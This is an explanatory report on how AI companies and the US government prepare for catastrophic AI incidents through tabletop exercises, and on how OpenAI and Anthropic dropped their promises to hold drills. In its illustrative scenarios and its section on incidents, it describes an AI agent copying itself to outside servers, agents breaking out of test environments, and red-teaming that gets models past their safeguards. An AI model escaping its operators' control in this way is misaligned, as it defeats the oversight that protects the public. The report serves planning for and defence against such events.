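# Tabletop exercises that AI companies use to prepare for catastrophic incidents: what they can and cannot achieve

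## What is a tabletop exercise?

Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 2026) that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for the public and political revolt that could follow a catastrophe caused by AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams hold "preparedness exercises" to discuss a range of possible scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment.

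The activity OpenAI describes comes closest to a tabletop exercise, which is a guided discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency talk through their decisions as an invented scenario unfolds, without operating any real systems. Most of the written rules for such exercises come from governments, which use the exercises to prepare for chemical spills, cyberattacks and other emergencies. The US manual is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It is still in use; in June 2026 the US government asked for public comment on the programme's paperwork in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Companies have had official advice for two decades, since NIST (2006), the US standards agency, summarised a guide to exercises that a single organisation can run for its computer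 emergency plans.

### How an exercise runs

Planners decide what an exercise is for before they write its story, as the British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) advises. They then set objectives, each specific enough for an observer to judge afterwards whether the participants met it. The objectives determine a "master question", which states the problem the exercise is meant to solve, in a single statement if possible. In FEMA's model objective, the staff of an imaginary Central City must receive, write and send out a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) might want to know whether its night staff can say who has the authority to take a model offline.

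The next step is to write a scenario, which has to be plausible and hard enough to test the objectives. The Cabinet Office warns against treating it as a forecast. The written story stops at a "jumping off point", where the participants take over. The people who wrote it normally stay out of the discussion because they know what is coming.

Several roles recur in the official guides, though one person may fill more than one in a small exercise. A director is responsible for the whole exercise and approves its objectives. A facilitator presents the scenario and keeps the discussion focused on the objectives. The players are the people who would hold the same jobs in a real emergency, and evaluators and note takers record what the players decide and why. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency,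 recommends discussion-based exercises for political decision-makers and middle to senior managers, and hands-on exercises for response teams and analysts. A tabletop therefore mostly gives practice to the people who issue instructions and tends to leave out those who carry them out.

The facilitator describes the opening situation and then presents a series of injects, which are new pieces of information that force a decision. Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) is sending requests to machines outside the company during a test. The players must decide whether to stop the test and who may order it. In the next inject, a hosting company calls to say that the same agent is running on its servers. Half an hour later, a journalist asks for a comment. The players now have to agree on what they know, which outsiders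 to tell, and who speaks for the company. They may discover that two departments each thought the other was responsible for speaking for the company.

FEMA's formal definition of an inject applies only to exercises in which people carry out real tasks. In those exercises, controllers deliver scripted messages from a timed list. In a tabletop, the facilitator delivers injects on a looser schedule and can hold one back if the group is still arguing usefully about the last. The facilitator should also remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", because a manager who fears blame will recite the plan instead of admitting that nobody has read it.

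Immediately after play ends, the players discuss what went well and what did not in a short meeting that emergency planners call a hotwash. The facilitators and evaluators then compare notes separately. Their main task is to work out where the group's actions differed from what the existing plans called for, and why. The cause may be a problem with the plan rather than a mistake by the players.

The evaluators write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and which faults need repair. At a further meeting, the organisation turns the faults into corrective actions, which are specific repairs that each have a named owner and a deadline. In FEMA's example, the imaginary Central City finds that its organisations are confused about who does what at a chemical spill. The city commits to holding a seminar on their roles, finishing the planning within 90 days and identifying everyone it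 must invite within 105. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* advises organisations to track such actions until they are complete and to have a system for checking the repairs afterwards.

This last stage is the easiest to skip, because by then everyone has gone back to their ordinary work. Without it, the players may still have learned something, but the plan they would use in a real emergency is the same as before. The Cabinet Office adds that if an exercise shows a plan to be perfect, the planners probably wasted the chance to exercise something else.

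### The ladder of exercises

A tabletop is one of seven types in the FEMA manual. Four rest on discussion and three on action.

| Type | What the participants do | What it can test that the type above it in this list cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Listen to presentations about plans, powers and procedures | The starting point: whether people know what the plan is |
| Workshop | Draft a plan, policy or agreement together | Whether the people concerned can agree on a plan |
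| Tabletop exercise | Talk through their decisions in an unfolding scenario | Whether the plan makes sense against a particular event, and whether people understand their roles in it |
| Game | Make moves under set rules, often in two or more teams | What follows from a decision, including how other players react |
| Drill | Carry out one real task, such as sending an alert | Whether staff can do that task to a set standard |
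| Functional exercise | Carry out several linked tasks in real time, usually without moving people or equipment | Whether teams can work together under pressure of time |
| Full-scale exercise | Deploy real people and equipment, often from several organisations | Whether help arrives, and whether organisations can coordinate on the ground |

The ladder is only a rough ordering of exercise types. A drill is simpler and much narrower than a game, and ranks higher only because participants have to carry out a task. FEMA advises organisations to build up from simpler exercises to more complex ones over several years, but adds that they need not take the types in order. The official guides also disagree about where games belong. Zacharis and colleagues class them as hands-on exercises, because they have in mind contests on a simulated computer network, while FEMA classes them as discussion.

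The most important difference between these exercises is whether people discuss a response or carry it out. In the 15-minute alert example, Central City's staff can use a tabletop to establish who writes the alert, who approves it and which system sends it. They can also discover that the only person with the password is on holiday. But they can't find out whether the alert would go out in 15 minutes, because nobody sends one. Similarly, players can say "we would restore the system from backup" and move on, but only a drill or a functional exercise will show whether the backup loads.

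Tabletop exercises are relatively quick to plan and run. According to Zacharis and colleagues, a tabletop lasts two to eight hours and takes four to eight weeks to plan, against 16 to 32 weeks for a drill. Their planning figures need some caution, because the same guide elsewhere gives six months as the minimum for any discussion-based exercise. The British government's summary of exercise types, in the annexes to *Exercising Best Practice*, also describes tabletops as lasting hours, not days, and needing relatively little preparation. Senior executives can spare an afternoon, and a discussion cannot break a service that customers depend on. A tabletop is therefore a sensible first exercise for an organisation whose plan is new or untested. Judging how far the benefits carry over to a real disaster requires separate evidence.

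### Wargames, red-teaming and threat modelling

People often use the names of related methods interchangeably. Axios wrote of executives "gaming out" scenarios and of "red-teaming", while OpenAI referred to exercises.

A wargame has opposing players, and their moves change the outcome. In the invented case above, the hosting company calls no matter what the players have decided, because the planners wrote the call in advance. In a wargame, another team might play the agent, or a criminal who has taken control of it. If the developer cut off one route, that team would look for another, and the rules or an umpire would determine whether it succeeded. The closest category in the FEMA manual is the "game", which also includes games with no opponent and games with scripted consequences. Nobody in an ordinary tabletop is trying to defeat the plan, so a weakness in it can go unnoticed if the planners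 did not think of an inject that would expose it.

Red-teaming means attacking a system or a plan to find its faults. At an AI company the target is usually a model, and testers try to get around its safeguards or make it give forbidden help. This reveals weaknesses in the model, whereas a tabletop reveals weaknesses in how people would respond once the safeguards had failed. When the target is a plan, red-teaming can resemble a tabletop. The "stress test" in British guidance, for example, is a discussion that challenges the players' assumptions and procedures. The red-teaming in Curi's article is probably of this looser kind, since it deals with worst-case scenarios and the politics that would follow.

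Threat modelling means listing the ways harm could arise, including who might cause it, by what route, and against what target. Unlike a tabletop exercise, it needs no players or unfolding story, and it normally comes before the exercise. FEMA expects planners to base their scenario on an assessment of threats, hazards and risks. A danger missing from the threat model is unlikely to appear in the exercise.

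### The incidents at issue

AI companies have three main kinds of incident to prepare for, and each leaves them with different means of stopping it.

In a misuse incident, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the attacker's account, but it cannot cut off access once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines.

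In a loss of control, an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop it. One example is the agent that turns up on another company's servers. The Axios article includes another possibility, a group of agents breaking out of an internal test environment. The company may have no culprit to block, and its staff may be unsure for some time what the system is doing.

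Model theft means an outsider copies a model's weights, the very large set of numbers it learns in training and needs to work. An intruder might use an employee's stolen password to download them. The thief could then remove the model's safeguards and run it elsewhere, where the developer could not monitor it or switch it off. The theft may lead to a misuse incident, perhaps months later, so it is hard to fit into an exercise that lasts one afternoon.

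### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three separate channels for passing on information when something has gone wrong or looks as if it might. The Forum is an industry-funded non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know about weaknesses and threats so that all of them can learn and prevent harm. They do this continuously, before any particular incident. Information sharing depends heavily on trust, and companies will hold back if they think sharing may bring a penalty or help a competitor.

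Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority that a defined type of incident has happened. Its purpose is oversight. The report goes one way, typically from the company to the authority, within a set period after the event. The law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily.

Incident response means containing, limiting and recovering from an incident once it is known. The developer's technical, legal and security teams lead it in real time, and outside lawyers, investigators or government agencies join in serious cases. Those involved share information in whatever direction the response requires.

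The example of the invented agent shows how sharing, response and reporting fit together. Sharing is what a rival developer might have done months earlier by warning its peers that agents of this type had tried to leave their test environments. Response is stopping the test and helping the hosting company shut down the copy. Reporting is telling the authority named in the law by the legal deadline, which the players may have to do while the response is still under way and the cause is still unclear. A tabletop mainly rehearses response, but a good inject can also require players to consider their duty to report.

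The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report an incident does not give anyone the capacity to deal with it, which bears directly on exercises. An authority may receive a prompt and accurate notice but have no staff who can act on it. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of what companies must report, with near-misses and lesser warning signs shared voluntarily. It argues that a flood of minor reports would bury the serious ones. That worry is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a narrow definition would let them decide whether anyone outside the industry learned of a near-miss.

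## What exercises have AI companies run, and with whom?

The public evidence consists of one news article about private planning in 2026, a short statement from OpenAI, and what a US government agency has published about two exercises it held with AI companies in 2024. The agency has published far more than the companies, but its exercises dealt with security incidents in AI systems. The executives planning in 2026 mostly fear that an AI system will help to bring down something else, such as the banks or the power supply.

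### The Axios report of October 2026

The executives in Curi's 9 October 2026 Axios article anticipate an event large enough to cut people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They think a cyberattack is the most likely cause. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Curi does not say how many insiders said this, where they work or what they would count as major. Although the forecast is decent evidence of the mood inside the industry, it is weak evidence of the risk.

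Much of the article concerns politics. The public already distrusts AI, and Curi writes that a first case of serious harm would deepen hostility to the technology and to industry leaders such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Curi adds that it would also hurt President Trump politically, because he has been reluctant to regulate AI.

The planners assume that Democrats, stronger after the midterm elections, will move fast to shut AI down. Curi was writing 25 days before those elections, so the planners were guessing both the result and the response. They also expect the attempt to face difficulties, because an ageing Congress may struggle to understand the subject and the economy now depends so heavily on building AI infrastructure that slowing the work could do serious damage. People can also download open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights, and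 use them to cause harm, whatever happens to the companies' own services. Even if Democrats held both the House and the Senate, the companies would expect divided politics, including within the Democratic Party.

All of these are reasons a shutdown might fail. Executives who plan only for that outcome will get little practice for a shutdown that Congress orders and that stays in force. A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington cooperated during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis, which is some reason to take that possibility seriously.

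Curi reports that the planners red-team worst-case scenarios and concentrate mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first catastrophe. Existing proposals include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development and a compulsory kill switch. The kill switch has support in both parties and parts of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

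Curi does not say who would take a model offline, which bank or utility the company would call first, or whether anyone writes down the faults the planning exposes. On this evidence, the planning resembles political strategy at least as much as an emergency exercise.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the scenarios in the company's preparedness exercises are "not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a variety of circumstances. This confirms that OpenAI holds exercises, but not that its executives are rehearsing for a public revolt. The spokesperson may have meant quite different sessions, such as a security team practising for a stolen password. The remark about inevitability responds to Curi's claim that many top AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is bound to happen. The two statements can both be true, because a company can plan for an event without taking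 an official view of its likelihood, whatever its staff privately expect. Anthropic declined to comment, so the only evidence about its part in the planning comes from unnamed sources.

Curi's opening sentence names Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies together, but nothing in the article indicates that they are planning jointly, and each may well be planning alone. The article also doesn't use the word "tabletop", so later writers who apply it to the same planning are using their own term.

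Other outlets repeated the story within a day, in stronger terms. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026) said AI leaders believe a major incident "is inevitable within the next 6 to 12 months". Curi had reported separately that many top researchers and executives think a major incident is inevitable, without giving a date, and that many insiders expect one within a year, without calling it certain. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* also mentioned a "runaway AI wreaking havoc", although a human attacker is just as prominent in Curi's account. Tom's Hardware credited Axios and used the same OpenAI statement. The three articles should be counted as one source.

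### The US government's exercises with AI companies in 2024

The US federal government held its first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of US critical infrastructure, organised it. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA unit in which companies and government agencies plan together, led the session. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia.

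CISA named 13 companies that took part, including three members of the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon (through its cloud business), Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included the chipmaker Nvidia, the data company Palantir, Cisco, IBM, and several young firms that sell security for AI systems. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice also sent people, and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed, according to CyberScoop (2024). CISA did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta. They may have taken part, since the list ends with "other leading technology firms", but CISA was keen to publicise the event and would probably have named them.

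The participants worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system and discussed how they would share information and coordinate their response. Sandy Reback of the security company Palo Alto Networks described the task as simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system", so the AI system was the target of the attack. In the event that executives were planning for in 2026, the AI is instead the weapon or the culprit, and the victims are banks, utilities and their customers. Some of the work, such as finding the right official to call, would be the same in either case, but a discussion of how to contain a compromised model doesn't cover how to manage without electricity for a week.

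Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that Clayton Romans, then the JCDC's associate director, said the exercise had helped CISA work out whom to contact in the private sector during an AI incident, and had helped companies work out whom to contact in government. This gain is modest but believable, because participants can easily discover in a four-hour discussion that nobody knows whom to call. Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks, said the exercise had also let participants discuss current threats and speculate about new ones.

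The other testimonials are less informative. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, called security "a team sport", and Bret Arsenault of Microsoft said that practising response scenarios drives learning. Both were quoted in CISA's own press release, and their companies had taken part in the exercise or hosted it. No independent evaluator reported on the exercise. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletops, but has since posted it on the web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The page has no after-action report. One of the stated objectives was to find weaknesses in the incident response plans of industry and government, so CISA presumably has an unpublished list of them.

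Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. This time CISA brought in critical infrastructure operators that were starting to use AI, alongside AI companies. They tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two exercises. If a little over 50 attended the first, roughly 100 attended the second.

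The second exercise is more relevant to a failure of banking or power because of who was invited, but it is harder to assess. CISA's page for the series does not name the participants or provide the second scenario, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI returned or whether any bank attended. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that AI-assisted hacking most threatens small operators with few resources, in sectors such as water, energy, healthcare and local government. CISA invited infrastructure operators that were among the first to build AI into their operations, and small utilities are unlikely to have been among them.

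CISA had planned to publish the playbook by the end of 2024 and released it in January 2025. It is meant to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to security incidents involving AI systems. People discussed a problem, somebody drafted a plan, and a second group tested the draft before publication, which is fairly close to what the official guides advise. No comparable public record exists for any of the exercises that the companies run for themselves.

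### What became of CISA's programme

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. In September 2025, eight months after the release, its page for the exercise series still described the playbook as yet to be written and listed only two exercises. An outdated web page proves little by itself, but the JCDC, the unit responsible, had by then lost most of its support staff. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the unit lost more than 100 contractors when a contract expired in July 2025 and the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew it in time. One of the outlet's unnamed sources said that ten remained.

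The rest of the agency shrank as well. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. The president proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs in the following year's budget, though the acting director told staff that CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for its most important work. That April, Federal News Network reported that the agency's cyber partnerships faced a "standstill" amid the cuts (*CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts*, 2026).

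In early October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on the security risks of AI that is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. That role overlaps heavily with what CISA's JCDC was doing in 2024, yet CISA had no visible part in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was still absent from public discussion of the task force a month later, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

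CISA may have held further exercises without publicising them. But the main benefit Romans described in 2024 was knowing whom to call, and some of that benefit has probably gone because contacts have left in the two years since.

### Events that look like joint exercises

The Frontier Model Forum would be the obvious host for an exercise between rival developers. Under an agreement signed in March 2025, its members already share sensitive information about weaknesses in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. They may use that information to strengthen their incident response plans, among other purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes the agreement, regular meetings of biosecurity experts, technical reports and a conference event in Paris, but mentions no tabletop exercise or drill.

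In a May 2026 brief on incidents, the Frontier Model Forum advised that organisations respond better when they have playbooks, "tested escalation procedures" and existing relationships with outsiders. Escalation procedures set out who must be told as an incident gets worse, and organisations usually test them by holding exercises. The brief does not report that any member has done so. It says the first year of information sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but does not describe any of them. Two days later, the Forum presented the same material at a NIST workshop. The slides explain terms and recommend practices but contain no exercise scenario.

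Legal caution may be part of the reason. In June 2026, Meserole asked policymakers for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. Competitors in a joint exercise would have to discuss their weaknesses and plans in some detail, and company lawyers could easily be unsure whether those laws allow it. This is an inference, as neither Meserole nor the Forum gives legal caution as a reason for not holding a joint exercise.

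Two other events from the summer of 2026 are easy to mistake for company exercises. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act at once on AI-enabled cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The letter is not evidence that the signatories ran an exercise together. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise in which members of Congress weighed their responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. The players were legislators, so it counts as a company exercise only if an AI developer turns out to have helped run it.

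### Which exercises were joint and which were internal

Only the two CISA exercises were demonstrably joint, and in both cases a government agency brought the participants together.

| Exercise | Who took part | Joint or internal | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's first exercise, June 2024 | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, ten other named companies and several government agencies | Joint | Participants, length, purpose and scenario, but no findings |
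| CISA's second exercise, later in 2024 | AI companies and infrastructure operators, whom CISA's page does not name | Joint | Host, purpose and the playbook that followed, but no scenario or findings |
| OpenAI's preparedness exercises | OpenAI's own teams | Internal, as far as OpenAI's statement goes | A two-sentence statement |
| Planning for a public revolt, reported in October 2026 | Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies | Unknown | Curi's article, based on unnamed sources |

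Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear in the table. CISA did not name them among its participants, Curi does not mention them, and the Forum's annual report and its brief on incidents describe no exercise by those of the three that are members. Microsoft and Amazon appear only because they exercised with the government in 2024. Neither CISA nor Curi describes either company running its own exercise.

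This is weak evidence that these companies do not rehearse. None of those documents was meant to list company exercises, and a company has good reasons not to publicize an exercise in which its managers found that a plan did not work. Large technology companies commonly hold internal exercises for ordinary cyberattacks, and some of these may already include scenarios in which an AI model misbehaves or malicious actors obtain it. Written promises to hold drills would not show that the drills took place.

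## What have the companies promised, or been required, to rehearse?

OpenAI and Anthropic each included a promise to rehearse emergencies in their safety frameworks, and each later removed it. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These frameworks are voluntary, and companies can change them at any time. Rules in California, New York and the European Union now impose firmer duties, but these concern plans and reports, and a company can meet them without holding an exercise.

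### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained the more specific promise. It set up a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company, which would call for safety drills at least once a year. But the yearly minimum was only "recommended", and OpenAI's leadership had the final say over the group's proposals.

OpenAI wanted the drills to build "muscle memory", so that staff would have a default response in a fast-moving emergency. It also wanted to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", which is a frank and sensible reason for a drill, because no technical test reproduces the pressure on a manager who has to take a profitable model offline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, wanted to go further and give four groups a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency. OpenAI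 instead left the decision with the chief executive or a deputy, so a useful drill would have needed one of them to take part.

Sixteen months later OpenAI withdrew the promise. The change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) records a decision to "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of "continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness of our safeguards". Red-teaming does not establish how staff should respond when an attacker gets past a safeguard, including who should call the chief executive.

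The 2025 version still has some provision for testing people. OpenAI requires security staff to be on call around the clock for its more dangerous models. It also lists possible tests of its safeguards, and a few come close to a drill. One would check whether people with the right expertise understand an alarm from a monitoring system and act on it before serious harm occurs. Another would measure how long the company takes to fix a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). But OpenAI offers these as examples and does not commit to any of them.

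OpenAI has since faced something close to the emergencies it had planned to practise. The 2023 draft included a worked example in which staff forecast that a model would reach "critical" ability in cyberattacks, and leadership had to respond on a fast track. In 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The evidence had come in over a few days, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. If a model reaches the critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. The Astra case suggests that a company will get little notice before it faces such a decision, though it may handle the decision well without practice.

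Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI held any yearly drills while its promise was in effect, because neither version of the framework records one. OpenAI's statement to Axios in October 2026 indicates that it now holds exercises of some kind, so it may have continued the drills after dropping the promise.

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about its plans. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that it was improving its incident response, particularly its protocols for AI safety incidents (*Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the new laws. OpenAI (2026) called the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The company now has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for judging how severe an incident is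 and notifying the right teams. After a real incident, staff may write a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and unfinished repairs, much as an after-action report does after an exercise. OpenAI's account of the plan does not mention rehearsing it.

### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic promised exercises in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and repeated the promise in version 2.2, of May 2025, which commits it to write procedures for incident scenarios and "run exercises to ensure our readiness" for them. The policy's three examples are pausing the training of a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe jailbreaks or vulnerabilities in a model already in use, which could mean restricting customers' access.

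These examples cover model theft and misuse reasonably well. They do not include an agent that its operators cannot stop, although Anthropic did not present the list as complete. The promise also included no timetable or commitment to publish results.

By July 2026, Anthropic's promise to hold exercises was gone. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has eight governance measures, including a named officer responsible for the policy and protection for employees who report breaches, but no exercises. Anthropic almost certainly removed the promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, since its notes on the later revisions describe other changes. OpenAI had told readers in one line that it was putting drills aside, and why. Anthropic's changelog calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate post for the reasoning, but does not mention the removal of the exercises.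 In that post, Anthropic (2026) gave greater transparency and accountability as one of its aims, which a promise to hold exercises and report on them would have served.

Anthropic sometimes publishes its own lapses. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished a round of model evaluations three days late under the first version of the policy. The page, which logs updates up to May 2026, has no statement confirming that an exercise took place, though one would have been just as easy to write. Version 3.4 calls for an outside reviewer to check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. But the policy no longer requires an exercise, so the reviewer cannot fault the company for skipping one.

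Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals with target dates. In October 2026, these included having a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, and broadly strengthening internal security by July 2027. The public goals do not include an incident exercise, though Anthropic keeps some of the roadmap private.

Anthropic had also just completed a red-teaming goal. Its automated system attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons, and matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic can publish a score for that kind of test, but it is much harder to score how well executives handle an emergency. That may be part of why both companies now promise to test their safeguards but make no such promise about how their people would respond.

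### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are not known to have promised drills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It identified nine common elements, such as rules for protecting model weights and schedules for evaluations, but incident exercises are not among them. That is decent evidence that rehearsal is not a normal part of these policies, although version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in METR's sample, did promise it.

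Google DeepMind has a "response plan", but it seems intended to make a newly capable model safe rather than to respond to an emergency. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, the plan applies when a model reaches an alert threshold, and bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council then review and approve it. xAI commits itself to less, as the policy METR quotes only outlines procedures that xAI "may utilize".

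All five companies set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also set conditions for halting its development. Meta, for instance, promises to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if it cannot reduce the danger. These promises most need rehearsal, because stopping an expensive training run while a competitor is close behind takes someone with clear authority and a procedure that staff have tried. Anthropic evidently recognized this in 2024, when it put a pause in training first on its list of scenarios.

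### What the rules require

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must outline the company's system for responding to incidents, and the company must review the framework every year, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

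Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and within 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this duty covers all frontier developers, including those too small to be required to publish a framework.

Because a developer must "comply with" its own SB 53 framework, it has a reason to keep that framework vague. If the framework promised a yearly exercise, the developer would have to hold one. It could not lawfully make materially false statements about having done so, and the law protects employees who report violations, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. A developer avoids these risks if it leaves exercises out of its framework.

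Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary and keeps a separate document for SB 53, which covers how it responds to safety incidents. The promise to run exercises was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic could delete it without breaking the law. When Anthropic announced the separate document in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments to transparency practices, such as publishing safety tests. Within about two months, its own commitment to exercises was gone.

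OpenAI's two documents also differ in the size of disaster they address. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for the new laws covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A long failure at a bank or power company could easily fall between these thresholds, and then only the second document would clearly apply.

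An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent auditors to check each year, starting in 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. This would have made promises easier to check, because an auditor could have asked when a developer last ran an exercise and what it fixed afterward. The enacted law does not require these audits.

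New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates broadly similar duties for large developers from January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act, including reporting serious incidents. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, and the shortest is for failures of critical infrastructure, which AI executives told Axios they fear.

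| Rule | What the company must have in writing | Deadline for reporting | Must it rehearse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers incident response | 15 days, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published account of how it manages severe risks | 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, and a process for tracking and reporting serious incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach such as stolen weights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |

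Other dangerous industries have stricter rules. Operators of US nuclear plants, for example, must hold emergency exercises that a federal regulator evaluates.

### Why a duty to report does not create the ability to respond

Supporters of compulsory reporting hope it will prompt governments to help. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says that governments need to hear of critical incidents so that they can "intervene before they escalate into catastrophic outcomes". For that to work, the report has to reach someone who can intervene while there is still time.

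Suppose again that an AI agent has copied itself to a hosting company's servers. Someone at the developer must first recognise that this may be a critical safety incident under California law, which depends partly on how much risk it poses to people. If nobody seems to be in imminent danger, the company has 15 days to report. That gives it time to investigate, but it is far too slow for containment. By then the agent may have spread to other servers, or the hosting company may have deleted it on the first afternoon.

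A report within 24 hours is more likely to be useful. It goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to fires, floods and earthquakes. Officials there can warn hospitals or utilities, which helps if they know whom to warn and what to advise. They cannot retrain the developer's model or log in to the hosting company's servers. The people who can stop the agent work for the two companies, and filing the report does not give them the passwords, phone numbers or authority they need to act.

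Incident reports may be more useful in the long run than during the incident. If officials see the same failure at several companies, they can warn the rest of the industry, and planners can build better scenarios from real cases. During the incident, reporting to the state is extra work for the engineers and lawyers who understand the problem best, and under the EU code they may have only two days to do it. A company that has practised will know who drafts the notice while the others keep working. One that has only a written plan may have to decide this during the emergency. It could still meet the legal deadline even if nobody on the night shift knew how to take the model offline.

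## How would an AI-caused attack on banks or the power grid be rehearsed?

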